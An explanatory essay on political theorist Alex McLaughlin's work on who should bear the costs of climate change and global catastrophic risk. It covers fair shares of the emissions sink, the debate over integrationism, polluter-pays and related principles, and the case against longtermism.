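# Alex McLaughlin on Who Is Responsible for Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks

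## What has Alex McLaughlin asked about responsibility for catastrophic risk?

Alex McLaughlin is a political theorist at the University of Exeter who writes about what states and people owe one another in the face of climate change. Some of this work grew out of a fellowship at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose staff study dangers that could end civilisation or the human species. Reducing such dangers takes money and energy, and means giving up economic growth. McLaughlin asks who should bear these burdens, and what follows when the states that ought to bear them refuse.

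McLaughlin described the central problem in an interview, CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020), a few weeks after the fellowship began. There is a moral imperative to reduce humanity's exposure to existential risk and another to relieve global injustice, and the two seem to conflict in some cases that climate change has produced. High-emitting states have done so little to cut their emissions that the world can release only a limited amount more without serious danger, and poorer countries need part of that amount to develop. McLaughlin called the structure of these cases tragic. In the new project, McLaughlin aimed to work out what rights and duties different agents (people, states or anything else that can hold a duty) have in such cases, and then to use the results in policy advocacy.

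The collision is easiest to see with a carbon budget, the total emissions the world can still release without passing a chosen limit on warming. McLaughlin (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, points out that with such a budget, the world could keep up essentially no yearly level of emissions forever. The useful question is how quickly emissions have to fall to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 units remain in the emissions budget. Rich countries emit 30 units a year and poor countries 10. The poor countries will need 150 units in total to bring electricity to everyone, because they can't afford clean energy. After eight years, 80 units remain and the poor countries still need 70, so the rich countries can emit for only four more months. If they continue to the end of the ninth year, only 40 units remain, but the poor countries still need 60. Unless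 somebody supplies the poor countries with clean energy, either some of their people go without electricity or the world exceeds its limit.

In the thesis, McLaughlin cites International Energy Agency figures showing that 1.2 billion people lack electricity and 2.7 billion lack clean cooking facilities. McLaughlin also cites an estimate from the end of 2018 that the world would warm by about 3°C even if governments kept their pledges. By the time of the interview, McLaughlin thought the world would probably miss both of the usual targets, 1.5°C and 2°C, and said a core motive for the project was that people who are now poor must not bear the burden of getting out of this situation.

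McLaughlin studied modern history and politics at Southampton, stayed for a master's degree in global politics, and in 2015 won a place on the Leverhulme doctoral programme in climate justice at the University of Reading. The doctoral thesis is dated April 2019. After teaching at Reading for a year, McLaughlin began a three-year British Academy fellowship at CSER in September 2020. McLaughlin moved to Exeter in 2023 as Lecturer in Global Political Theory and, according to the university's staff profile, is still a research affiliate of CSER.

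On the same profile, McLaughlin divides the research into three overlapping strands. The current project is about protest, specifically how far people may go in resisting climate injustice and whether the usual ways of thinking about civil disobedience apply. The second strand, which comes out of the thesis, is about fairness in global climate policy. The third is at an earlier stage and is the closest to CSER's concerns. Activists often talk about extinction and catastrophe but political theorists rarely do, and McLaughlin wants to know whether the theorists are right to avoid the subject.

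### The basic terms

Some of the terms that recur in this work have narrower meanings than they do elsewhere. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) defines existential risk as the risk of an event or process that, alone or combined with others, threatens human extinction. Warming would count if it set off wars and epidemics that killed everyone, even if the heat itself killed few people.

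The definition deliberately leaves open why extinction would be bad, whereas longtermists, who hold that making the far future go well is a key moral priority, build the loss of future value into the term. It also doesn't cover threats to smaller groups. Settler colonialism, for example, threatened the existence of whole indigenous cultures, and that could reasonably be called an existential risk to them. McLaughlin accepts this and cites it as one reason for having reservations about the term, but keeps to the species-wide sense because it is the prominent one and because the survival of the species might itself bear on climate justice.

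A global catastrophic risk is a danger of destroying a significant proportion of humanity, probably without causing extinction. A famine that killed one person in four would be such a catastrophe. McLaughlin assumes only that it is not unreasonable to worry that climate change could end in catastrophe, or even in extinction, and does not assume that extinction is likely.

Philosophers of climate justice also sort the costs of climate change into three kinds. Mitigation costs fall on whoever cuts emissions or protects the forests and other sinks that absorb them. The thesis gives an example from Ecuador, whose government offered to leave an estimated 846 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní rainforest if richer countries contributed $3.6 billion, half of what the oil was worth. They did not, and the drilling began. If Ecuador had left the oil in the ground anyway, the lost income would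 have been a mitigation cost, and Ecuador would have borne it alone to protect a forest that benefits everybody by absorbing carbon.

Adaptation costs are the costs of protecting people from the warming that does occur, such as by building a sea wall. Impact costs are the harms that occur despite mitigation and adaptation, such as flooded houses and failed harvests. Money is a poor measure of some of these harms. McLaughlin discusses the Naskapi of Quebec and Labrador, who have traditionally hunted migratory caribou for food, clothing and shelter, and for whom the animals also have religious meaning. Warming is shifting the herds' routes and reducing their numbers. Even if someone replaced the food and clothing, the Naskapi would still have lost part of what a good life is for them. A cost-sharing scheme that counted only economic costs would miss this loss, and could therefore be unfair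 even if it calculated those costs correctly.

When people worry about catastrophe, they have impact costs in mind, mass death and the collapse of societies, but most of the philosophical argument has been about how to share the costs of mitigation and adaptation. Theorists need some view of how much climate harm is too much, because that determines how much mitigation and adaptation there is to share out. Simon Caney, a political philosopher, calls the permissible level the Just Target. But until recently, as McLaughlin observes, philosophers mostly borrowed the level from international agreements and argued about the sharing.

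The remaining pair of terms, ideal and nonideal theory, concerns whether people do what they should. Ten farmers on a flood plain need a levee, and in fairness each should build a tenth of it. Ideal theory sets out duties as if everyone will comply, so it need only include this division. But if three farmers don't do their share, must the other seven build the missing stretch, and may they take the three farmers' shovels to do it? Nonideal theory, in McLaughlin's usage, is political theory that does not assume full compliance, so it has to cover such questions. In the climate case, those who fail to do their share are above all the high-emitting states, and their failure is usually called noncompliance.

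### Who must act and who must pay

"Responsibility" is ambiguous in these debates. It may mean an agent's fair share of a common burden (distributive responsibility) or the duty to put a bad situation right (remedial responsibility). Remedial responsibility can fall on someone who did nothing to cause the situation.

Suppose a quarry company blasts a hillside and cracks the dam above a village. The blasting also drains a nearby marsh, leaving its owner, who had no part in it, with valuable farmland. The dam will fail within days, and only the regional government has the engineers and machines to repair it. The government therefore has a remedial responsibility to send them, whoever was at fault. This does not settle who should pay for the repair afterwards.

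For that second question, the thesis sets out three principles that philosophers have applied to climate change. The polluter pays principle would make the quarry company pay, because it caused the damage. Under the beneficiary pays principle, the marsh owner would owe something, having gained from the blasting. Under the ability to pay principle, whoever can best afford the repair would pay, regardless of how the crack came about, and here that is probably the government again. The differences between these principles are easy to overlook with climate change, since the countries that burned the most fossil fuel are mostly the ones that are now rich. But the principles differ on who should pay when a country emitted heavily in the past and has since become poor, or when the emissions came from people who died a century ago.

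The term "remedial responsibility" comes from the political philosopher David Miller. McLaughlin uses it in the thesis when reporting the views of the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, in the narrower sense of asking an agent to fix what it has broken. In that sense, the quarry company would have remedial responsibility and the government would not. McLaughlin usually uses the phrase "burden sharing" instead, and asks in the thesis who ought to bear the burdens of preventing intolerable climate change, which is a question about how to distribute them fairly. McLaughlin allows that considerations other than fairness will also affect what governments should do all things considered.

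The thesis also distinguishes between a principle and a theory of distributive justice, a distinction that recurs in the later papers. A principle tells people how to share a particular benefit or burden, such as the cost of the dam. A theory covers all the benefits and burdens among a group, so someone applying it would want to know what the company, the landowner and the villagers already had before deciding what any of them should pay. McLaughlin has returned several times to the question of whether a principle for sharing the costs of climate change can be justified without such a theory.

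### The papers and their scope

McLaughlin was already asking about responsibility in an early outline of the doctoral project, *Climate Change and Distributive Justice*, which had three questions. Do duties of justice stop at the borders of a political community, given that emissions harm people far away and not yet born? Should theorists consider the costs of mitigation and adaptation separately from other matters of justice? And may the present generation leave some of the cost of mitigation to later generations?

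McLaughlin has worked on the second of these questions the longest. In "Integrationism, practice-dependence and global justice" (2023), McLaughlin asks whether theorists should unify their principles across the different domains of global politics. In *Global egalitarianism and climate change* (2024), McLaughlin asks more concretely how people who believe in global equality should share out the Earth's capacity to absorb emissions.

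Two papers are about the very poor. The political philosopher Henry Shue had argued since the early 1990s that the world's poorest people should not have to share the costs of mitigation. *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present* (2019) comments on whether his justification still holds in changed circumstances. *The limit of climate justice* (2020, in a journal issue in 2023) is about the conflict in the worked example above, and considers what happens to the protection of the poor when rich countries' inaction means that honouring it would add to the warming.

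McLaughlin turned to extinction and protest later. In the 2024 paper on existential risk, McLaughlin tries to explain why philosophers of climate justice hardly mention extinction, and to find out whether they have reason to. In "Visionaries and Crackpots, Maniacs and Saints" (2025), McLaughlin asks what kind of politics longtermism leads to. "Climate Resistance and the Far Future" (2024) is about how the delay between emissions and the harm they do affects future people's ability to resist the injustice done to them. McLaughlin wrote the newest paper, *Not just war* (2026), with Robert Jubb, one of the two supervisors of the thesis. They ask whether the dominant form of just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how people may fight, could justify violence in climate protest.

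Nearly all of this work is about climate change. The 2023 paper on integrationism is about method in theories of global justice, with climate as one domain among others, and the 2025 paper on longtermism deals with existential risks in general. McLaughlin has not published a theory of who must pay to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. In the 2020 interview, McLaughlin remarked that the interaction of social, natural and technological systems probably creates many more existential risks than people think, but the published arguments about fair shares are about climate change.

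Readers have to infer what McLaughlin's arguments about climate change imply for other risks. Climate change has a known cause, a carbon budget that scientists can estimate, and a long record of how much of it each country has used. A pandemic that began with a chance mutation would have nothing comparable. If one of McLaughlin's arguments depends on somebody having taken too much of a shared resource, it could not apply to that pandemic without changes, but an argument that depends only on who can afford to help might.

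## Who should pay for reducing the risk?

McLaughlin's main argument about who should pay does depend on somebody having taken too much. It concerns the emissions sink, meaning the Earth's atmosphere, oceans and forests considered as one resource that can absorb a limited amount of greenhouse gas before warming passes an acceptable level. In the 2024 paper on global egalitarianism, McLaughlin finds the same structure in many arguments about climate justice and names it the Fair Share View. It has three steps:

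1. There is a limit on how much of a resource everyone together may use.
2. Each agent has a fair share within that limit.
3. An agent that exceeds its fair share is liable for at least some of the costs of the overuse.

Suppose two countries with equal populations share a budget of 100 units of emissions. Country A uses 80 and country B uses 40, exceeding the budget by 20. If fair shares are equal, each country was entitled to 50, so A used 30 too many and B left 10 unused. If making up for each of the 20 excess units costs $1 billion, A owes some or all of the $20 billion and B owes nothing. The three steps don't determine exactly how much A owes or in what form. A might pay in money or accept a smaller emissions allowance later.

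The equal shares in this example come from emissions egalitarianism, the view that the emissions sink needs its own principle of equality, regardless of how much people have of other things. McLaughlin thinks many people like this view partly because it lets them work out how far the countries that industrialised early exceeded their share. These people are convinced that those countries did exceed it and owe a debt to the global South. Bolivia once based a proposal to the United Nations on such a debt.

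### The case for integrationism

Integrationists think that shares of emissions should follow from a general theory of distributive justice, which covers everything that affects how well people's lives go. *Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) defends this view at length. Caney believes in global equality, and objects only to applying it to emissions in isolation.

If justice concerns people's total package of goods, someone with a small emissions allowance and plenty of everything else has no complaint. Caney grants that some goods need their own rule. Nobody should have fewer votes than a neighbour in exchange for more money, because equal votes express equal standing as citizens. But the ability to emit greenhouse gases has no such meaning, and Caney classes it with holidays and larger houses. Arguing that the atmosphere belongs to everyone does not justify a separate rule for emissions either,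 because the fish of the open ocean, the minerals of the deep seabed and the orbits that satellites use plausibly belong to everyone too. Someone who wants to share the global commons equally should share out the total value of all these things.

Besides, people don't want emissions for their own sake. Suppose one person may emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and another only three-quarters of a tonne, but both get the same amount of energy because the state has improved the second person's energy efficiency. An emissions egalitarian has to call this unfair, which Caney finds very odd.

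Caney thinks that leaving poverty and trade out of negotiations on emissions would make deadlock more likely, rather than improve the chance of agreement as one might argue. China, India, Brazil and South Africa strongly oppose treating emissions separately from development. And when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, they linked limits on the gases that destroy it to money, new technology and the threat of trade restrictions.

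Chris Armstrong, the other integrationist McLaughlin discusses, makes a similar case about natural resources in general, which Armstrong calls "tremendously important, but nothing special". Armstrong would use their benefits to make people's wellbeing more equal, with exceptions for people who have improved a particular resource or are attached to it, but doubts that anyone has such a special claim to the emissions sink.

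In the example, if A is cold and poor while B has rivers for hydroelectric power, an integrationist might conclude that A was entitled to all 80 of its units. If A is rich and could easily have built wind farms, its fair share might have been 20. The integrationist can't work out A's fair share, or charge A for exceeding it, without knowing what else each country has.

### What integrationists lose

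McLaughlin thinks egalitarians should not accept this result. Caney argues that because justice concerns total packages, we have no reason to give emissions a principle of their own. This follows only if such a reason could come only from distributive justice, an assumption McLaughlin calls Direct Application. We might also want a separate principle for emissions so that we can tell who has overused the sink.

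This is awkward for Caney in particular, who had earlier defended the polluter pays principle and written that historical responsibility presupposes some account of fair shares. To find fair shares, Caney starts from a theory of justice, checks that the natural world can support what the theory requires, works out what emissions people need for the things they are entitled to, allows for other sources of energy, and lets political institutions choose among the remaining combinations. McLaughlin replies that the necessary institutions don't exist and never have, so nobody can use this method to find out who emitted too much in the past.

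Caney could answer that the theory of justice in the first step already includes principles about what people inherit from past wrongs. But someone applying the method still has to explain why the past emissions were wrong. If they were wrong because the emitters took more than their fair share, the reasoning is circular, since one has to know the fair shares at the start and the method only yields them at the end. To avoid this, Caney would have to identify a different wrong, such as the harm the emissions did.

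An integrationist could also try to calculate past shares without the institutions. McLaughlin constructs a version of this for integrationists, in which a country's fair share in any period is whatever would make people's lives more equally good, adjusted for the country's access to other energy. This would take a great deal of information, since it requires estimating how well off every country was, and what other energy it had, at many points over two centuries. And for much of that time most poor countries had no industry in which to use an allowance, so a larger share in 1850 would not have made them better off unless they could have sold it or obtained the technology.

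The lack of industry is less of a problem for recent emissions, which are a large part of the total. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, notes that the world emitted as much between 1990 and 2015 as between 1751 and 1989. An integrationist could set aside nineteenth-century emissions, and with them much of the early industrialisers' debt, and still try to assign historical responsibility for about half of the emissions up to 2015.

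The integrationist could instead drop fair shares and charge every country in proportion to its total emissions. A would then pay two-thirds of the $20 billion and B one-third, even though B used less than half the budget. McLaughlin argues that this fits badly with integrationism, because integrationists deny that all emissions matter equally. They think a tonne that lifts someone out of poverty matters more than a tonne that heats a swimming pool. Equal harm per tonne would justify charging the same for both, but greenhouse gases stay in different parts of the biosphere for different lengths of time, and combine with other emissions before they hurt anyone. Some philosophers answer that each tonne at least raises the expected harm, but McLaughlin thinks an integrationist would need a further argument for charging on that basis.

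This is the least convincing of McLaughlin's replies. Diesel does more good in a hospital generator than in a yacht, but the expected damage to everyone else may be about the same. An integrationist could consider the good it does when deciding who may burn it, and the expected damage when deciding who pays.

McLaughlin also considers luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has warned that this view could have a strange implication. If future people are richer than we are, climate harm might reduce an undeserved inequality between them and us, so we would promote equality by doing nothing about climate change. McLaughlin doubts that future people will be as well off as we are without large cuts in emissions, and points out that warming especially hurts people who are disadvantaged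 now.

McLaughlin thinks a luck egalitarian could usually support charging past heavy emitters, because they are mostly rich and their wealth is largely a matter of luck. But a country that emitted heavily and then became poor through no fault of its own would also have to pay. A luck egalitarian who accepts historical responsibility as a general principle has to tolerate such cases, which means giving up Direct Application.

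McLaughlin's argument relies on the Fair Share View, which McLaughlin doesn't defend at length, relying instead on its plausibility and on how many philosophers use it. Someone who doesn't find the view attractive could agree that integrationists can't identify overuse and still be an integrationist. McLaughlin also assumes that global egalitarianism is correct, that it concerns wellbeing, and that it applies even between people who share no institutions. McLaughlin treats the sink as a common resource, setting aside the philosopher Megan Blomfield's objection that communities have territorial claims to parts of it, such as their forests.

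### Applied principles of global justice

McLaughlin suggests instead that egalitarians keep their theory but apply it less directly. The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished fundamental principles, which express our deepest convictions, from rules of regulation, which we adopt for their likely effects. McLaughlin thinks rules of regulation presuppose more certainty and more capable institutions than global politics has, and proposes "applied principles of global justice" in their place.

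An applied principle must let people identify actual agents who should pay, without waiting for new global institutions. Following it must also tend to reduce global inequality, though McLaughlin leaves open how much weight this should have. If the principle departs from what equality alone would require, some other moral consideration must justify the departure.

McLaughlin sketches how emissions egalitarianism might qualify. It identifies actual agents, and because heavy past emitters are mostly rich, charging them would generally reduce inequality. The size of the reduction would depend on the date from which emissions are counted, and on whether emissions from manufacturing count against the country that makes the goods or the one that buys them. The other moral consideration is respect between nations, which plausibly requires the early industrialisers to acknowledge that they constrained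 other countries' development. McLaughlin would protect the very poor from paying, and offers this as an illustration, not as a full defence of equal shares.

Egalitarians would still have a lot to argue about. McLaughlin acknowledges that if they insist strongly on reducing inequality, their applied principles will look much like integrationism. Otherwise, they could support charging the same countries very different amounts. McLaughlin is also closer to Caney here than the word "against" in the paper's title suggests. In a footnote, Caney allows that a theory with one fundamental aim may need separate rules for particular goods to achieve that aim. McLaughlin would also accept a separate rule that serves something other than equality, such as respect.

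McLaughlin had already rejected integrationism about climate burdens in a doctoral thesis (2019). Later, in *Integrationism, practice-dependence and global justice*, McLaughlin argued that theorists should reject the concept of integrationism altogether, because it is either trivial or hides the real disagreement between practice-dependent and practice-independent theorists, which is about the role of practices in political philosophy. Roughly, practice-dependent theorists believe that the right principles for something like international trade depend partly on what kind of practice it is, and practice-independent theorists deny this. Readers of the 2024 paper don't need to settle this dispute first, because in it McLaughlin grants the integrationists an egalitarianism that doesn't depend on any shared practice.

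### Polluters, beneficiaries and those able to pay

The polluter pays and beneficiary pays principles can both be based on fair shares. On one reading of the polluter pays principle, a polluter is anyone who uses more of a resource than they should, so A is a polluter and B is not, despite its 40 units. The beneficiary pays principle requires that someone has gained from an injustice, and A's overuse can be that injustice. A third country that grew rich by selling machinery to A during the boom might therefore owe part of the cost, even if it hadn't overused anything. The ability to pay principle depends on neither fair shares nor history, so B would pay if A had since gone bankrupt and B had become rich.

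Henry Shue, quoted in Bourban's *Mitigation Duties*, argues that these principles nevertheless "converge at the practical core". The rich industrial countries emitted the most, gained the most and can afford the most. Shue concludes that a state that ranks high on every measure should act at once, and that the exact ranking can be settled later.

Shue also offers a way to hold countries responsible for the past without a theory of fair shares. The United States treats the wealth from its industrialisation as its own, while the damage spreads to everyone. To be consistent, if it claims the benefits, it should also accept responsibility for the damage. McLaughlin does not test this alternative, and it seems to be one that an integrationist could adopt.

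The agreement is looser when someone calculates how much each country should pay. Bourban reproduces an index, the Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which gives equal weight to a country's responsibility (its emissions since 1990) and its capacity (its income above a development threshold). In 2010 the United States had 29.2% of the world's responsibility and 29.7% of its capacity, so it would pay about the same under either principle. But Russia had 9.4% of the responsibility and only 2.3% of the capacity, so it would pay about four times as much under the first principle as under the second. Japan had 5.0% of the responsibility and 10.2% of the capacity.

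### Companies and cities

McLaughlin writes mainly about states, but adds that the agents who overused the sink may "perhaps" be individuals or corporations within them. The second step is difficult to apply to a corporation. A country's equal share follows from its population, but an oil company has no population, so it isn't clear what ExxonMobil's equal share would be. The same tonne of carbon dioxide could also be charged for twice, since it can be counted against a driver, a country and the company that sold the petrol.

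Collins, in *Corporations’ Duties in a Changing Climate*, argues that companies can have duties without such a share. Companies can be moral agents, Collins argues, because they have procedures for making decisions and can aim to make a profit without ignoring everything else. They have climate duties if they can reduce the harm, if they benefit from injustice or if they culpably cause climate change, and the duties are weightier when more than one of these is true. The injustice is governments' failure to regulate emissions, and companies profit from that failure. Collins dates the culpability from about 1986, when emitters could no longer plausibly deny that they knew, or should have known, about the damage.

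A company can act only through its members, so Collins says they have duties too. Shareholders should vote for directors who care about sustainability, and even an employee who reads gas meters should use whatever influence the job allows.

Collins and Bourban both cite 2014 figures by Richard Heede, who traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement, including state-owned ones. Bourban argues that the large fossil-fuel producers must move to low-carbon energy and stop obstructing other people's efforts. ExxonMobil spent roughly $16 million in the years up to 2005 spreading misleading claims about climate science, which would have been wrong even if the company had emitted nothing.

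Cities do have populations, so their equal shares are easy to calculate, but they often depend on national governments for railways and power grids. Bourban thinks a city's duty is to plan its energy, transport, land use and waste to cut emissions fairly, which is harder than just cutting them. Vancouver reduced its emissions while its population grew by 27%, but housing prices soared. In Birmingham, England, a drive for energy efficiency cut emissions much less than the city expected, and the average energy bill rose by 75% between 2004 and 2014.

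Extending the Fair Share View to companies and cities would require a rule for dividing a country's liability among them so that no tonne is paid for twice, and McLaughlin does not offer one.

### A risk without a culprit

Jones argues that researchers misunderstand global catastrophic risks if they ignore global justice. They have often described climate change as the sum of everybody's small choices, although the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emitted between 1751 and 2017, and Africa about 3%. Jones wants researchers to ask who produces a danger, who would suffer most from it and who gains or loses when governments respond. Jones wants them to ask the same questions about other risks, including pandemics, nuclear weapons, volcanoes and AI.

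The Fair Share View does not appear to cover an asteroid on course for the Earth. McLaughlin does not discuss this case, so the reasoning here is inferred from the three steps. People have not overused any common resource, so there is no limit to apply, and without a limit there are no fair shares to exceed. The polluter pays and beneficiary pays principles don't help either, because nobody sent the asteroid and nobody gained from an injustice that sent it. That leaves ability to pay, under which the states with money and rockets would pay.

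One could talk about fair shares of the cost instead. Suppose deflecting the asteroid would cost $800 billion. Divided equally, that is about $100 per person worldwide, which is a small sum in Switzerland and a large one in Malawi. An egalitarian would surely want to know what else people have before dividing the cost, and this is how integrationists reason. McLaughlin's main complaint was that integrationists can't identify those who overused the sink. That complaint doesn't apply to an asteroid, because nobody has overused anything. McLaughlin's case against integrationism therefore seems to apply only to risks that, like climate change, have a history of overuse.

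Applied principles of global justice would still be useful, and ability to pay could be one of them. Jones's questions would matter too. If a mission deflected the asteroid only partway, the asteroid might hit a different country, and there would then be someone to blame.

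## Does the danger of extinction change what is owed or what comes first?

Anyone arguing about who should pay to deflect an asteroid would mention extinction, and climate activists often mention it too. Greta Thunberg told a London protest organised by Extinction Rebellion that "we are now facing an existential crisis". Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, wrote in 2019 that whether climate change wipes out humanity largely depends on revolutionary changes within the next decade. Philosophers of climate justice seldom describe climate change as a threat to human survival, and McLaughlin considers two explanations for this in the 2024 paper on existential risk.

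### Could warming cause extinction?

The simplest explanation would be that the activists are wrong, and some of the best-known writers on existential risk think they are. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord finds it "difficult to see" how even 13°C of warming could directly threaten humanity's existence, because people could still grow crops in some regions and survive without air conditioning in some places. William MacAskill, another longtermist philosopher, suggests that rich countries could adapt to 7 to 10°C and that temperate regions would come through "relatively unscathed".

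McLaughlin gives three replies. The first is that the science doesn't support such confidence. Few researchers have studied warming this extreme, and some who have studied it came to strikingly different conclusions. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, collected statements from climate and environmental scientists who consider MacAskill's claims seriously misguided.

The second reply is that warming might cause harm indirectly, by leading to a major war, helping diseases spread, or straining so many systems that they all fail together. Ord instead asks whether people could farm and go outdoors at a given temperature. The indirect harms could occur well below 13°C, so it is only partly reassuring that forecasts of warming have become less extreme.

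Ord could accept much of this, since the 13°C claim is only about direct effects. Ord estimates that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which is low but not negligible. McLaughlin offers no estimate, but needs to show only that nobody should rule out extinction, and the first two replies show that.

The third reply is that Ord and MacAskill couldn't explain the philosophers' silence even if they were right about the science, because the silence is much older than their books. Philosophers of climate justice would also be reluctant to defer to Ord and MacAskill, whose view of the politics is so different from their own. Henry Shue calls political action on climate change "shamefully and pathetically unambitious", while MacAskill writes that "we are making great progress". As far as McLaughlin can tell, they are describing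 the same record. Ord also warns against apportioning blame or making the protection of the future a partisan issue, but who is to blame is perhaps the most prominent question in debates about climate justice.

### Why the Just Target leaves extinction out

In McLaughlin's own view, extinction never comes up because philosophers set the limit on warming so low. The demanding form of Caney's Just Target requires that climate change not worsen inequality within or between generations. A more modest form requires that it leave everyone able to get basic goods such as food, education and healthcare. Darrel Moellendorf asks that climate change not set back the effort to end global poverty. Stephen Gardiner considers this too narrow and would also forbid severe harm to nonhuman nature.

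Warming far below the level that would kill most of humanity would violate every one of these targets, so the primary duties to cut emissions don't rest on the danger of extinction. Suppose a city bans factories from putting enough lead in its river to harm children's development. Officials dividing the cost of filters among the factories have no reason to discuss the dose that would kill everyone in the city. But if the factories ignore the rule and the lead keeps rising, the lethal dose becomes relevant.

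The climate case is similar. Moellendorf's target is generally considered the least demanding, yet he thinks that warming above 1.5°C would breach it. He also thinks the world probably can't stay below 1.5°C without substantial geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). If even this target is out of reach, so are the stricter ones. Philosophers who assumed that everyone would comply could leave extinction out, but McLaughlin thinks they should reconsider now that states have failed to comply for so long.

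McLaughlin admits that this explanation is hard to prove. But it fits how these philosophers use the word "catastrophe", mostly to show that climate change is serious before they discuss how to share the costs. McLaughlin also notes that extinction has probably featured more in the related debate about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one.

The explanation also seems to leave out uncertainty. Governments choose a carbon budget, not a temperature, and any budget gives only some chance of staying below the limit. Suppose one budget gives a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, and a smaller, more expensive one gives a five-in-six chance. Whether the smaller budget is worth the extra cost depends partly on how bad things could get above 1.5°C. So even if everyone complied, the danger of extinction might affect what people owe by affecting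 how cautious the budget should be.

### Would causing extinction be a further wrong?

States that keep emitting already wrong the people who will suffer from the warming. If they endanger the species, they might commit a further wrong. Longtermists would explain this further wrong by the future happiness that extinction would prevent. McLaughlin doubts that this explanation would persuade many philosophers of climate justice, who base their targets on fairness and on people's right to a minimum standard of living. McLaughlin considers two other explanations.

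Johann Frick, a moral philosopher, thinks that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, because of capacities such as complex language, moral sensitivity and the appreciation of art and science. Each generation therefore has some reason to ensure humanity's survival. Frick can hold this view without wanting as many people as possible, just as someone can want a language to survive without wanting everybody to speak it. On Frick's view, extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered, for example if everyone painlessly stopped having children.

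McLaughlin first doubts that this reason adds much. Any warming severe enough to threaten extinction would cause enormous suffering, and our duties to prevent that suffering are far weightier. This seems right about how much states should do, since they already have more than enough reason to cut emissions. But the question was whether endangering humanity is a further wrong, and it can be one even if it is less serious. An arsonist who burns down an occupied museum does something much worse to the people inside than to the paintings, but destroying the paintings is also wrong.

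The second doubt is that Frick treats humanity as an undifferentiated whole. Much work on climate justice is about how some people have dominated others, including indigenous peoples whose ways of life are at risk from warming. McLaughlin worries that the "rational thought" and "scientific knowledge" on Frick's list express one culture's idea of what is valuable about human beings. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the list, but a weaker reason to reject final value altogether. Someone who values the variety of human cultures has reason to regret extinction, because it would end all of them, including the Naskapi's.

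In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler looks for the harm of extinction in the lives of people already alive. He imagines that humanity becomes infertile, so everyone now alive lives out a natural life but nobody comes after them. Cancer researchers might then see no point in work that would take a century, but Scheffler expects a more general apathy that would extend to activities that don't depend on future results. If he is right, anyone who threatens humanity's future also threatens present people's ability to find their lives meaningful.

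McLaughlin considers this the more promising of the two accounts, and notes that we can partly test it because many people already believe that climate change threatens humanity. A 2021 survey of young people found that distress about the climate was correlated with beliefs that they have no future and that humanity is doomed. But they were angry and afraid, and mostly not in complete despair. They also had reason to fear for themselves and their families, which Scheffler's infertility example deliberately excludes.

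This is only weak evidence against Scheffler, because in the example everyone knows that humanity will end, while young people who fear climate change can still hope to prevent the worst. McLaughlin recognises this, and suggests that the effect might grow if warming gets worse and people become more certain. McLaughlin also suggests that endangering people's ability to find meaning might be wrong even if misinformation keeps most of them from noticing the danger. This is harder to accept, because it isn't clear how a danger people don't know about would make their lives feel pointless.

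McLaughlin is more optimistic about a third use for the danger of extinction, in working out how far protesters may go.

### Longtermism and political priorities

For longtermists, the danger of extinction mainly changes what should come first. Theories of justice between generations usually concern what we owe the people who will live after us, such as a tolerable climate. Longtermists also count it as a loss if future people never exist. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, cite an estimate that at least 10 quadrillion people could still live even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If that is right, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. Strong longtermists, who think the far future is the key priority, can therefore rank a tiny reduction in this risk above relieving poverty today.

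McLaughlin rejects this ranking. In the abstract of "Visionaries and Crackpots, Maniacs and Saints", the 2025 paper on longtermism, McLaughlin argues that the focus on existential risk is implausible and leads longtermists to unattractive political positions. McLaughlin calls Ord's "grand strategy" for humanity antidemocratic and elitist, and says MacAskill's "political experimentalism" implies a crude libertarianism.

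Ord's grand strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020) has three stages. Humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then undertake a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best, and only after that try to achieve its potential. Ord sees no need to rush into space, because although the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies beyond our reach every year, the yearly loss is relatively small. Ord also wants to encourage rigorous debate now, because such debate makes the spread of an idea depend more on whether it is true.

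None of this sounds antidemocratic, and Haydn Belfield, who defends Ord in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, emphasises how much the long reflection leaves open. Belfield argues that longtermism doesn't commit anyone to transhumanism (the use of technology to change human nature), and that supporters of the long reflection specifically propose holding off on such enhancement. But if most voters in one country wanted to enhance their children during the reflection, either they would go ahead, and the reflection would have failed to keep the question open, or somebody with power over that country would stop them. Someone would also have to decide when the reflection was over. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that the long reflection sounds liberal in the abstract but risks illiberalism in practice, and recommends adapting existing liberal institutions instead.

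Cremer and Kemp had called the study of existential risk elitist before McLaughlin's paper. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They also argue that the field's dominant ideas are unusual. Under its original definition of existential catastrophe, an equal and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would count as one. Ord's reflection would not be elitist by Landemore's definition if everyone had a real say in it. The strategy would need institutions to guarantee that, and designing them is a large part of the problem.

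MacAskill's proposal, political experimentalism, starts from doubt about our present values. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress, and that we should not lock in the Western values we happen to have. Political experimentalism means increasing cultural and intellectual diversity so that people can discover better ways to live. He supports free speech, fairly free migration and charter cities, which have different laws from the country around them. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he compares the idea to John Stuart Mill's defence of individual liberty and free expression.

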